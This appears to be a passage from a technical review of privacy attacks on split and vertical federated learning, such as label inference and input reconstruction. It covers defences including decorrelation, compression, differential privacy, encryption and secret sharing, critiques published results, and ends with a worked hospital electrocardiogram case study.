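Liu and colleagues suspected that attacks on the head succeed mainly because the labels match visible differences between the inputs. To test this, they merged the original classes into fewer, more abstract ones and trained the joint model on the new labels. One CIFAR-10 task grouped aeroplanes with ships and cats with dogs, and one handwritten-digit task was to classify each digit as odd or even. They then repeated model completion and the clustering of smashed data.

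On handwritten digits, model completion inferred about 93% of the labels in the odd-or-even task, compared with 94% in the ten-class task. Their table lists 19% for the odd-or-even task, and they interpret the drop as a collapse, but the table's figures are rescaled to account for guessing. They divide the accuracy by the 50% that guessing achieves with two classes, then multiply by the 10% it achieves with ten, so even a perfect attack on two classes scores only 20%. Reversing the calculation gives 18.66% × 5 = 93%. For clustering, the actual accuracy was 85% in both tasks.

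The five-class version of CIFAR-10 shows the same problem. Model completion appears to fall from 30% to 24%, but its actual accuracy rose to 47%, compared with 20% for guessing. The attack's share of the possible improvement over guessing rose from 22% to 34%.

Some of the decline was real, since clustering on house numbers fell from twice the accuracy of guessing to no better than guessing. However, the original-task results match those for the shallowest cut in the next experiment, so the heads in this test were probably short and weak already. Liu and colleagues also point out that the mutual information between inputs and labels fell along with the attack scores, but merging classes can't increase it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that clustering depends on natural groups in the data, but it gives a bank with yes-or-no labels little reason to think it is safe from model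 completion.

### Moving the cut towards the input

The proposed remedy is to give the label holder more of the layers without changing the total number. The table shows the percentage of labels each attack inferred when there was one feature holder and the cut was either at the second-to-last layer of the whole network or three layers earlier.

| Dataset | Clustering, late cut | Clustering, early cut | Model completion, late cut | Model completion, early cut |
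|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| House numbers | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The earlier cut helped consistently when Liu and colleagues varied the width, depth and type of network. They say it reduces attacks to the level of random guessing, which is roughly true of clustering on CINIC-10, where guessing gives 10%, but not of model completion on any dataset. For traffic signs, which have 43 classes, guessing would give about 2%, but model completion still reached 65%. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, and the small gains they report are within the variation between runs.

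An earlier cut also doesn't remove label information from the gradients. Liu and Lyu's gradient clustering still worked on most of their datasets with the cut right after the first layer. Liu and colleagues, however, report that gradient attacks of this type performed poorly, even on handwritten digits. A bank should run the attack on its own system before relying on either study.

A shorter head helps the bank but puts the retailer's features at greater risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may expose more of the features and recommend a balance, but they didn't measure the effect. SDAR's results suggest how large it could be for images, since moving the cut from seven blocks back to four reduced the attack's reconstruction error from 0.0212 to 0.0084. Liu and colleagues also call their method free of overhead, which is true only of the total computation. The label holder has to compute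 the layers moved to its side, and each message grows if the earlier layer is wider.

### Does admitting more parties help?

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of feature holders from one to sixteen (fourteen for handwritten digits). As the number grew, each head's output contained less measurable information about the labels, and the body made up for it, an effect they call model compensation.

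But the experiment divided a fixed set of features among the parties, so with sixteen parties, each had only a sixteenth of every picture. A retailer that joins fifteen other companies keeps all its own columns. Its head may still learn less about the labels because the other heads contribute to the prediction, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the loss of features. The threat model also excludes collusion. If four of the sixteen parties worked together, they would have a quarter of the features, as many as one party had in the four-party test.

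Zhu and colleagues tested whether differences between clients' data protect the inputs when each client holds complete records. They divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet among the clients so that no two shared a class, and the clients took turns training a ResNet-20 with seven blocks on the client side.

| Dissimilar clients | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR's error | 0.0300 | 0.0383 | 0.0395 | 0.0419 |

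About 70% of the increase came with the second client. The server could probably recover some of the lost accuracy, because it can tell which client sent each batch and could collect separate auxiliary data for each. Clients with similar data, such as ten hospitals with the same kind of scans, get no such protection because their combined data resembles that of one large client.

Each new member also adds risk. In relay and split-federated training, one dishonest client can give the server the shared head, and the server then no longer needs SDAR. If each client independently has a 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 18% with ten clients and 28% with sixteen. Careful vetting lowers these figures, but they still grow with every client. In vertical learning, one dishonest party exposes less, but a new party can still try to infer the labels or plant a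 backdoor.

More data and better predictions are good reasons to admit another party, but privacy is not, because the measured protection is small and a single colluding client can cancel it.

### A procedure for choosing the cut

Designers can test several cuts before they use any private data, as follows.

1. **Rank the assets.** Each party lists what it would lose if its inputs, labels or part of the model leaked, or if someone corrupted the model. In vertical learning, the bank will usually want an early cut and the retailer a late one, so they should agree on the order before they see any results.
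2. **Set a limit on computation.** The weakest client determines how long the head can be. The number of weights is a poor guide to this, since ResNet-20's first four blocks contain 11% of the weights but do 45% of the arithmetic. *P3SL* (2025), a system for devices with different capacities, measures energy instead. A deeper cut with a smaller output saves energy on communication but uses more for computation.
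3. **Choose candidates where the output narrows.** In ResNet-20, a cut after the seventh block sends half as many values as one after the sixth. If the network never narrows, as in CLIP, a different network may help more than a different cut. A U-shaped system needs candidates for both cuts.
4. **Attack every candidate.** The designers train the system on public data similar to the private data and run the strongest attack available for each asset. If the head is public or shared, they should assume that the server has it. They should also attack at several stages of training, because Deng and colleagues found that leakage first fell as training went on and later rose again.
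5. **Compare the results with simple guesses.** For images, the baseline is a grey square, and for labels, it is the most common class. The designers discard every cut that fails on the most important asset and choose among the rest by the next one on the list.

How safe a cut appears can depend on the attack used to test it. P3SL uses UnSplit to compare cuts, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-20, UnSplit's error was between 0.066 and 0.068 at all four cuts. By that measure, every cut would look equally safe, but SDAR recovered clear images from the same network.

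*PrivaDE* (2025), a system for evaluating data before a sale, chooses cuts in a similar way. It tries to reconstruct the images at each candidate cut and accepts the cut if the reconstructions' structural similarity to the originals is below 0.3, the level it treats as unrecognisable. It also scores how well the other party could rebuild the hidden layers or reuse them for new tasks. A fixed threshold is convenient but only as reliable as the attack used to test the cut. On a similar measure, a cut at CLIP's last layer would have passed when tested with the LM attack, which scored 0.26, but failed with DRAG, which scored 0.67.

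Sometimes no cut meets both the clients' compute limit and the privacy requirement. If clients could do at most 60% of ResNet-20's arithmetic, only the cuts after blocks four and five in the SDAR table would remain, and the server can recover clear images at both. The designers would then have to change the network, add a defence or keep the data out of the system.

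## Choosing and testing a defence for what remains exposed

When no cut is safe enough, designers can change the messages the parties exchange. Each defence protects only certain messages, so it does not stop an attacker who uses a different one. The table groups the main defences by the message they protect.

| Message | Defence | Exposure it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed data | Decorrelation, LightSplit | Input reconstruction, in every configuration | Labels, false gradients, poisoning |
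| Smashed data | Averaging over clients | Input reconstruction, in U-shaped split-federated training | Whoever sees the data before averaging; labels |
| Smashed data | Homomorphic encryption | Input reconstruction, in the U-shape | Everything the client sends unencrypted |
| Smashed data and the tail's gradient | Function secret sharing | Input reconstruction and label inference, in the U-shape | Two servers that collude |
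| Gradient to a feature holder | Marvell | Inference of yes-or-no labels, in vertical learning | Labels inferred from the head; features |
| Gradient from the client's tail | Gradient Mirage | Recovery of text, in the U-shape | Smashed data |
| Gradient to the client | Hijacking detectors | A server that steers the head | Passive reconstruction |
| Head weights | SplitFed's noise on the head, secure aggregation | What the fed server learns about one client | Smashed data |

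Smashed data need the most attention, because every configuration sends them.

### Training the head to hide its input

Decorrelation penalises the head if its output still resembles its input. Zhu and colleagues tested it against their own attack, SDAR, with the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(g(f(X)),Y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{dCor}\big(f(X),X\big),$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The distance correlation, dCor, compares the distances between all pairs of inputs in a batch with the distances between their smashed data. It is 1 if the head only scales or rotates the inputs and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. A head that computes 3x triples every distance, so it scores 1. The penalty depends only on X and f(X), so the client can compute its gradient alone and add it to the one from the server.

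The results are for CIFAR-100 with seven of ResNet-20's nine blocks on the client.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR's error | 0.0220 | 0.0257 | 0.0314 | 0.0414 | 0.0433 |
| Training accuracy | 96.32% | 96.31% | 94.83% | 94.31% | 74.57% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that decorrelation is not a viable defence, because the strongest setting lowers accuracy by 22 points and the recovered images are still recognisable. However, their table shows that α = 0.4 gives the client nearly as much protection as the strongest setting and lowers accuracy by two points. The protection is still modest. The typical error per pixel rises from 15% of the brightness range to 20%, while a plain grey square would be off by about 26%. The accuracies were also measured on the training images, so the loss of accuracy on new images is unknown.

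Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, did worse. At a rate of 0.8, it raised the error only to 0.0250 and left training accuracy at 40%.

### Sending fewer numbers

LightSplit, by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, shrinks the smashed data before they leave the client. The server draws a random matrix R with d rows and k columns once, before training, and gives it to every client. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The client sends

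$$\tilde z = R^{\top}z,$$

which contains k numbers instead of d. The server turns them back into d numbers by computing Rz̃, or with a small trained network, and runs the body as usual.

Suppose R has the single column (0.6, 0.8). The patient from the small medical network, whose smashed data are (6, 2), then sends 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2. A patient with (2, 5) also sends 5.2, so the server can't use this number to tell the two patients apart, even though it knows R.

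Real data are less ambiguous, because most combinations of numbers don't form a plausible picture. Cihangiroglu and colleagues cite a proof that a few random measurements are enough to recover a signal that a generative model could have produced. They therefore add a second part, compaction, which penalises the distance between each example's projected data and the average for its class.

The next table gives SDAR's results on CIFAR-10 in the U-shape at a shallow cut. In every row except the first, one-eighth as many numbers are sent. LPIPS uses a neural network trained on images to measure how different two pictures look, so a higher value means better protection.

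| Smashed data | Error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0076 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Compressed by a trained layer | 0.0185 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| LightSplit without compaction | 0.0163 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| LightSplit, compaction 0.01 | 0.0263 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| LightSplit, compaction 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

LightSplit helps on every measure, but the best amount of compaction depends on the measure. In the opening CIFAR-10 example, it cuts traffic from 152.6 gigabytes to 19.1. In separate tests with ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 3% to 6% of its original value on CIFAR-10 and by 5% to 14% on CIFAR-100, depending on the compression. The SDAR test used a different network, so the protection and the accuracy loss were not measured on the same model. Compaction is also risky when each client keeps its own head. At a strength of 0.01 and the deeper of two cuts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell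 by a third with the fixed matrix and by 70% with the trained network.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues accept that the server can still learn what an average member of each class looks like. A worse side effect for a U-shaped system with secret labels is that compaction pulls patients with the same diagnosis together in the data the server receives, and clustering attacks exploit this kind of grouping. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and a hospital should do so before switching compaction on.

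Another way to send less is to keep only the largest activations. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, tested this on trained models, where the client runs the head and the server completes the prediction. Their client kept the largest 5% of activations, so it had to send their positions as well as their values. To see which leaked information about the image, they sent each alone and trained a decoder on similar images to reconstruct the input. For faces, they also checked whether a recognition program matched the reconstruction to the correct person among 211.

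| What the server receives | SSIM, Tiny ImageNet | SSIM, faces | Right person, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Their positions only | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Their values, at random positions | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the leak is in the positions, which engineers usually treat as harmless. The list of positions takes up less than 2% of the original traffic, yet a decoder that had never seen any picture of the people in the test could still identify one person in five from it. Encrypting or blurring only the values would therefore achieve very little. LightSplit avoids this leak because every client uses the same matrix for every input.

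### Averaging over clients

In *Guarding the Middle*, Zaland and colleagues add random noise to each image and then average the smashed data over groups of at least three clients. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the reconstruction error from 0.007 to 0.086 and lowered the structural similarity from 0.95 to 0.55. Averaging alone gave an error of 0.035 and a similarity of 0.75. The joint model's accuracy fell by 2 to 2.5 points.

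Results from the other networks provide little evidence about the defence. With a small convolutional network, the attack's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 before Zaland and colleagues added any protection and 0.285 afterwards. The similarity before protection was only 0.12, so the attack failed even without the defence.

It is also unclear what the server received. In the written description it gets only the group's average, but in the pseudocode each client's smashed data pass separately through a body that the group shares, which would leave those data exposed. If three patients with different diagnoses did share one averaged row, their clients' tails would all receive the same input, and a drop of only two points would be surprising.

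### What differential privacy can promise at the cut

Zaland and colleagues call their noise differentially private. A random procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

Adding noise can protect each patient without distorting the result much when the output is an update of the weights. A clinic can limit the length of each patient's gradient, add up 1,000 of them, and add noise about as large as one patient's contribution. The noise hides any one patient but changes the average by only about a thousandth of that contribution.

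At the cut, each row describes one patient and isn't averaged with other patients' rows. Noise that hides the whole input has to mask the differences between any two patients, but the model needs those differences. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, someone who sees the noisy row can tell which of two equally likely patients it came from at most e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% of the time. The model's body on the server works from the same noisy row, so if half of the patients are ill, its diagnoses can also be right at most 73% of the time.

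Zhu and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that differential privacy is not applicable to smashed data, because the head would have to produce nearly the same output for every input. They are right about predictions when the budget is small. But ε = 3 would allow 95% accuracy in principle, and training can tolerate noisier rows than prediction because errors partly cancel over many patients. However, budgets add up, so if the client sends each patient's row ten times at ε = 3, the guarantee for the whole training run may be as weak as ε = 30.

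Published systems don't refute the objection, because they either lose a lot of accuracy or promise much less. In an earlier experiment on heartbeats that Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, in *Split Ways*, describe, the strongest noise lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 50%. SplitFed's noise layer also needed a costly setting before it stopped an attack. Zaland and colleagues give no ε for their noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The usual formula for normally distributed noise is

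$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs. For CIFAR-10 pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1, Δ is √3,072 ≈ 55. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ would have to be about 268, some 2,700 times what they used. Their noise may still hinder an attacker, but only an attack can show by how much.

Anyone buying a "differentially private" split-learning system should ask which message has noise added to it, whether the guarantee covers a whole record, and what the total ε is over the full training run.

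### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, the server can add encrypted versions of 6 and 2 to get an encrypted 8, which only the client can decrypt. Zhu and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to split learning, because it handles additions and multiplications but can only approximate the non-linear steps between layers.

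*Split Ways* gets round this by giving the server almost nothing to do. The client runs both convolutional layers of a small heartbeat classifier and the final softmax, and the server runs one linear layer on encrypted smashed data. Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*, later revised the protocol. The figures are for one pass through 13,245 heartbeats. (The papers abbreviate the traffic as Mb and Tb, but the message sizes fit bytes.)

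| Protocol | Test accuracy | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 88.06% | 8.56 seconds | 33 megabytes |
| *Split Ways*, best setting | 85.41% | 4.2 hours | 4.5 terabytes |
| *Split Without a Leak*, best setting | 83.49% | 2.3 hours | 240 gigabytes |

An accuracy loss of 2.65 points is small, but training takes about 1,700 times as long. Nguyen and colleagues report that their version is six times faster and needs 160 times less traffic than the original, but they compare it with one of the original's slower settings. Compared with the original's best setting, their version is about 2 times faster and needs about 19 times less traffic.

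The revision was necessary because the first protocol let the server recover the encrypted smashed data. The client sent the server two unencrypted gradients, one for the server's output and one for its weights. For a single example, the weight gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the smashed data, so the server could recover the data by division. In the small medical network, the gradient for the second stage's output is 2 and the gradient for its weights is (12, 4). Dividing the second by the first gives the smashed data, (6, 2).

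For a batch, let the rows of Z be the smashed data and the rows of Δ the output gradients. The weight gradient is

$$G = \Delta^{\top}Z,$$

and the server can solve for Z if the batch is small enough. Nguyen and colleagues had the server ask for batches of five, one for each class, so that Δ would be square and the server could invert it. They obtained signals that resembled the patients' heartbeats. In fact a softmax makes every row of Δ add up to zero, so a five-by-five Δ has no exact inverse. Batches of four work better for the attacker, and four was the batch size in *Split Ways*.

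In the revised protocol, the client no longer sends G. The server computes it in encrypted form, which leaves the server's weights encrypted too. To stop errors from building up, the server masks these weights and sends them to the client, which decrypts and returns them. The server then removes the mask and can read its weights from both before and after the update. Because it trains by plain gradient descent, it can recover G by dividing the difference by the step size. So the revision, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, doesn't close the leak for small batches. The client could return the weights freshly encrypted instead, but the server would have to do more computation.

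The labels are more exposed. The client's tail in both protocols is only a softmax, so the output gradient for each example is p − y, and its one negative entry identifies the diagnosis. A U-shaped system that encrypts the smashed data but sends this gradient unencrypted therefore reveals the diagnosis even though it hides the heartbeat. The tail needs trainable layers of its own, though even those don't rule out the label attacks on the U-shape.

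### Splitting the computation between two servers

Function secret sharing replaces encryption with a second server. The client adds a random mask r to each activation z and sends z + r to both servers. It also gives each server a key for half of a function, such that the two halves add up to the correct result:

$$f_0(z+r) + f_1(z+r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. If z = 6 and r = 50, both servers see 56. One might compute 1,031 and the other −1,025, which add up to 6. Neither half reveals anything alone.

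*Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) uses this in the U-shaped configuration. Unlike the encrypted protocols, it lets the servers run several layers, including non-linear ones, and hides the labels by splitting them into shares as well. The table compares it with the same U-shaped network without protection, over ten passes through the data.

| Data | Protection | Training time | Traffic | Test accuracy |
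|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 1.4 minutes | 692 megabytes | 99.3% |
| | Secret sharing | 171 minutes | 1,434 megabytes | 97.2% |
| CIFAR | None | 1.2 minutes | 578 megabytes | 65.8% |
| | Secret sharing | 570 minutes | 2,217 megabytes | 45.8% |

The traffic is a fraction of what homomorphic encryption needs. Secret sharing itself doesn't seem to explain the loss of 20 points on CIFAR, because AriaNN, an older system that applies it to the whole network, reached 65.6% in the same tests. However, AriaNN took 2,234 minutes.

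The security argument assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that an attacker controls at most one of them. Two machines from one cloud company don't meet this condition. If the two servers pool their keys and messages, the protection is lost.

Both cryptographic methods also prevent the server from detecting poisoning, because a filter such as SecureSplit has to examine the smashed data, which the server can't read.

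### How to test a defence

A test should begin with a written list of what the attacker has: the messages, its own layers, anything that one dishonest client could pass on, and a stated amount of auxiliary data. The amount of auxiliary data can decide the result, and a test with only one arbitrary amount would not show this. In the study by Hoefler and colleagues, a decoder that received only positions reached a similarity of 0.17 with 100 auxiliary images and 0.41 with 100,000.

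Next, the attack has to work on the undefended system, and its results should change when the defence changes. Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran UnSplit against LightSplit and got exactly the same error at every compression level, at every compaction strength and with five further random matrices. The recovered pictures were all black. The attack itself seems to have broken down, so the result doesn't measure how much protection LightSplit gives.

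The attacker must then adapt to the defence. If the client decorrelates its head, the attacker's stand-in should train with the same penalty, as in Zhu and colleagues' test. A decoder should train on defended messages rather than ordinary ones. The type of attack may also have to change. For faces, Hoefler and colleagues reached a similarity of only 0.08 by searching for an image that would produce the observed positions, but 0.75 with a trained decoder.

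Testers should save the messages from every round, as a real server could, and attack both the most vulnerable round and several rounds together. If a client adds fresh noise to the same scan each time, averaging 100 reconstructions cuts the effect of the noise to about a tenth, as long as the head changes little in between.

The result should be compared with what an attacker could reconstruct from the auxiliary data alone. An attacker who knows that the pictures are faces can draw an average face without seeing any message. Hoefler and colleagues' random positions provide this baseline because they carry no information about the input. With them, the decoder scored 0.276 on faces and 0.142 on Tiny ImageNet. Anything above this baseline comes from the message. On Tiny ImageNet, the full activations scored 0.417 above the baseline and the actual positions alone scored 0.286 above it, so the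 positions kept 69% of the leak. For faces, they kept 84%.

### What to measure

Reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the pixels of two pictures, favours cautious reconstructions, so a sharp picture that is much too dark can have a larger error than a grey square.

Structural similarity corrects for some of this. For an original p and a reconstruction q, it is the product of two fractions:

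$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_p m_q + a}{m_p^2 + m_q^2 + a}\times\frac{2\,c + b}{v_p + v_q + b}.$$

The first fraction compares the average brightness, m, of the two pictures. The second uses the variances, v, and the covariance, c, of their pixels to compare contrast and pattern. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. A grey square has no pattern, so its covariance with any picture is zero and its score is close to zero. Neither measure shows whether a person is identifiable. For faces, testers should also run a recognition program, and for medical scans they should ask whether a doctor could make the diagnosis from the reconstruction. They should also report the worst cases, because an average can hide a few patients whose scans the attacker recovered almost perfectly.

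When a sensitive label is rare, tests of label leakage should report recall and precision, because accuracy alone is misleading. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a certain diagnosis. An attacker who guesses "no" for everyone is right 98% of the time but has learned nothing. A second attacker marks 300 patients, 180 of whom have the diagnosis. With 120 patients wrongly marked and 20 missed, this attacker's accuracy is only 98.6%. Yet the attacker has found 90% of the patients with the diagnosis (recall), and 60% of the marked patients have it (precision), compared with 2% in a random list.

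### Ten hospitals and an untrusted cloud

Suppose ten hospitals want to train a model that reads electrocardiograms. A cloud company offers its computers, but the hospitals don't trust it with the recordings or the diagnoses. In *Love or Hate?*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a suitable dataset of 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients, in five diagnostic classes. They trained with a single client, so the figures below are for all ten hospitals together.

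Vanilla split learning is unsuitable because the hospitals would have to upload the diagnoses. That leaves the U-shaped configuration. Without a defence, the cloud would receive smashed data in which some channels look very much like the original traces. The hospitals would also share a head and a tail, so they have to assume that a dishonest member could give both to the cloud.

The *Split Ways* protocol would encrypt the smashed data. For ten passes through the recordings, the published figures come to:

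| Setting | Test accuracy | Computing time | Traffic | Time to send it at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 67.7% | 2.6 minutes | 3.2 gigabytes | 25 seconds |
| Cheapest encryption | 65.3% | 21 hours | 19 terabytes | 43 hours |
| Most accurate encryption | 65.4% | 8.4 days | 1,156 terabytes | 107 days |

The least demanding setting is almost as accurate as the most demanding one, and the hospitals could accept three days. But it still sends the two unencrypted gradients, in batches of four, so the cloud could work out the diagnoses and the smashed data.

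The hospitals don't need to split the model. The whole network has 12,013 weights, and a single pass takes 10.6 seconds on one ordinary graphics card, compared with 15.6 seconds when the work is split with the cloud. Each hospital can train the complete model itself and use federated learning with secure aggregation to combine the results. Each upload would be about 48 kilobytes, and uploads and downloads for all ten hospitals over ten rounds would total about 10 megabytes. The cloud would see only sums of updates, to which the hospitals could add differentially private noise with a tolerable loss of accuracy. Averaging might need more than ten rounds to reach the same accuracy, but even a thousand would produce less than a gigabyte of traffic.

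If the hospitals need a network too large for their own machines, function secret sharing becomes the strongest option in this section, provided they can hire two cloud companies with no reason to cooperate. In the tests above, it multiplied training time by 119 for digits and by 475 for CIFAR, so a model that takes an hour to train without it might take five to twenty days. The hospitals would also have to check on public recordings that accuracy doesn't collapse as it did on CIFAR.

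If they can find only one cloud company, they must rely on defences such as LightSplit, which has no formal guarantee and whose published tests use pictures. They should first build the system on public electrocardiograms, give the test attacker the shared head and tail, and agree beforehand on what counts as failure. If a random list of patients would be 2% correct, they might reject any design that lets the attacker produce a list more than 4% correct. A design that allowed the attack with 180 correct names out of 300 would fail that test because the list is 60% correct, even though the attack's overall accuracy is within a percentage point of guessing "no" for everyone.
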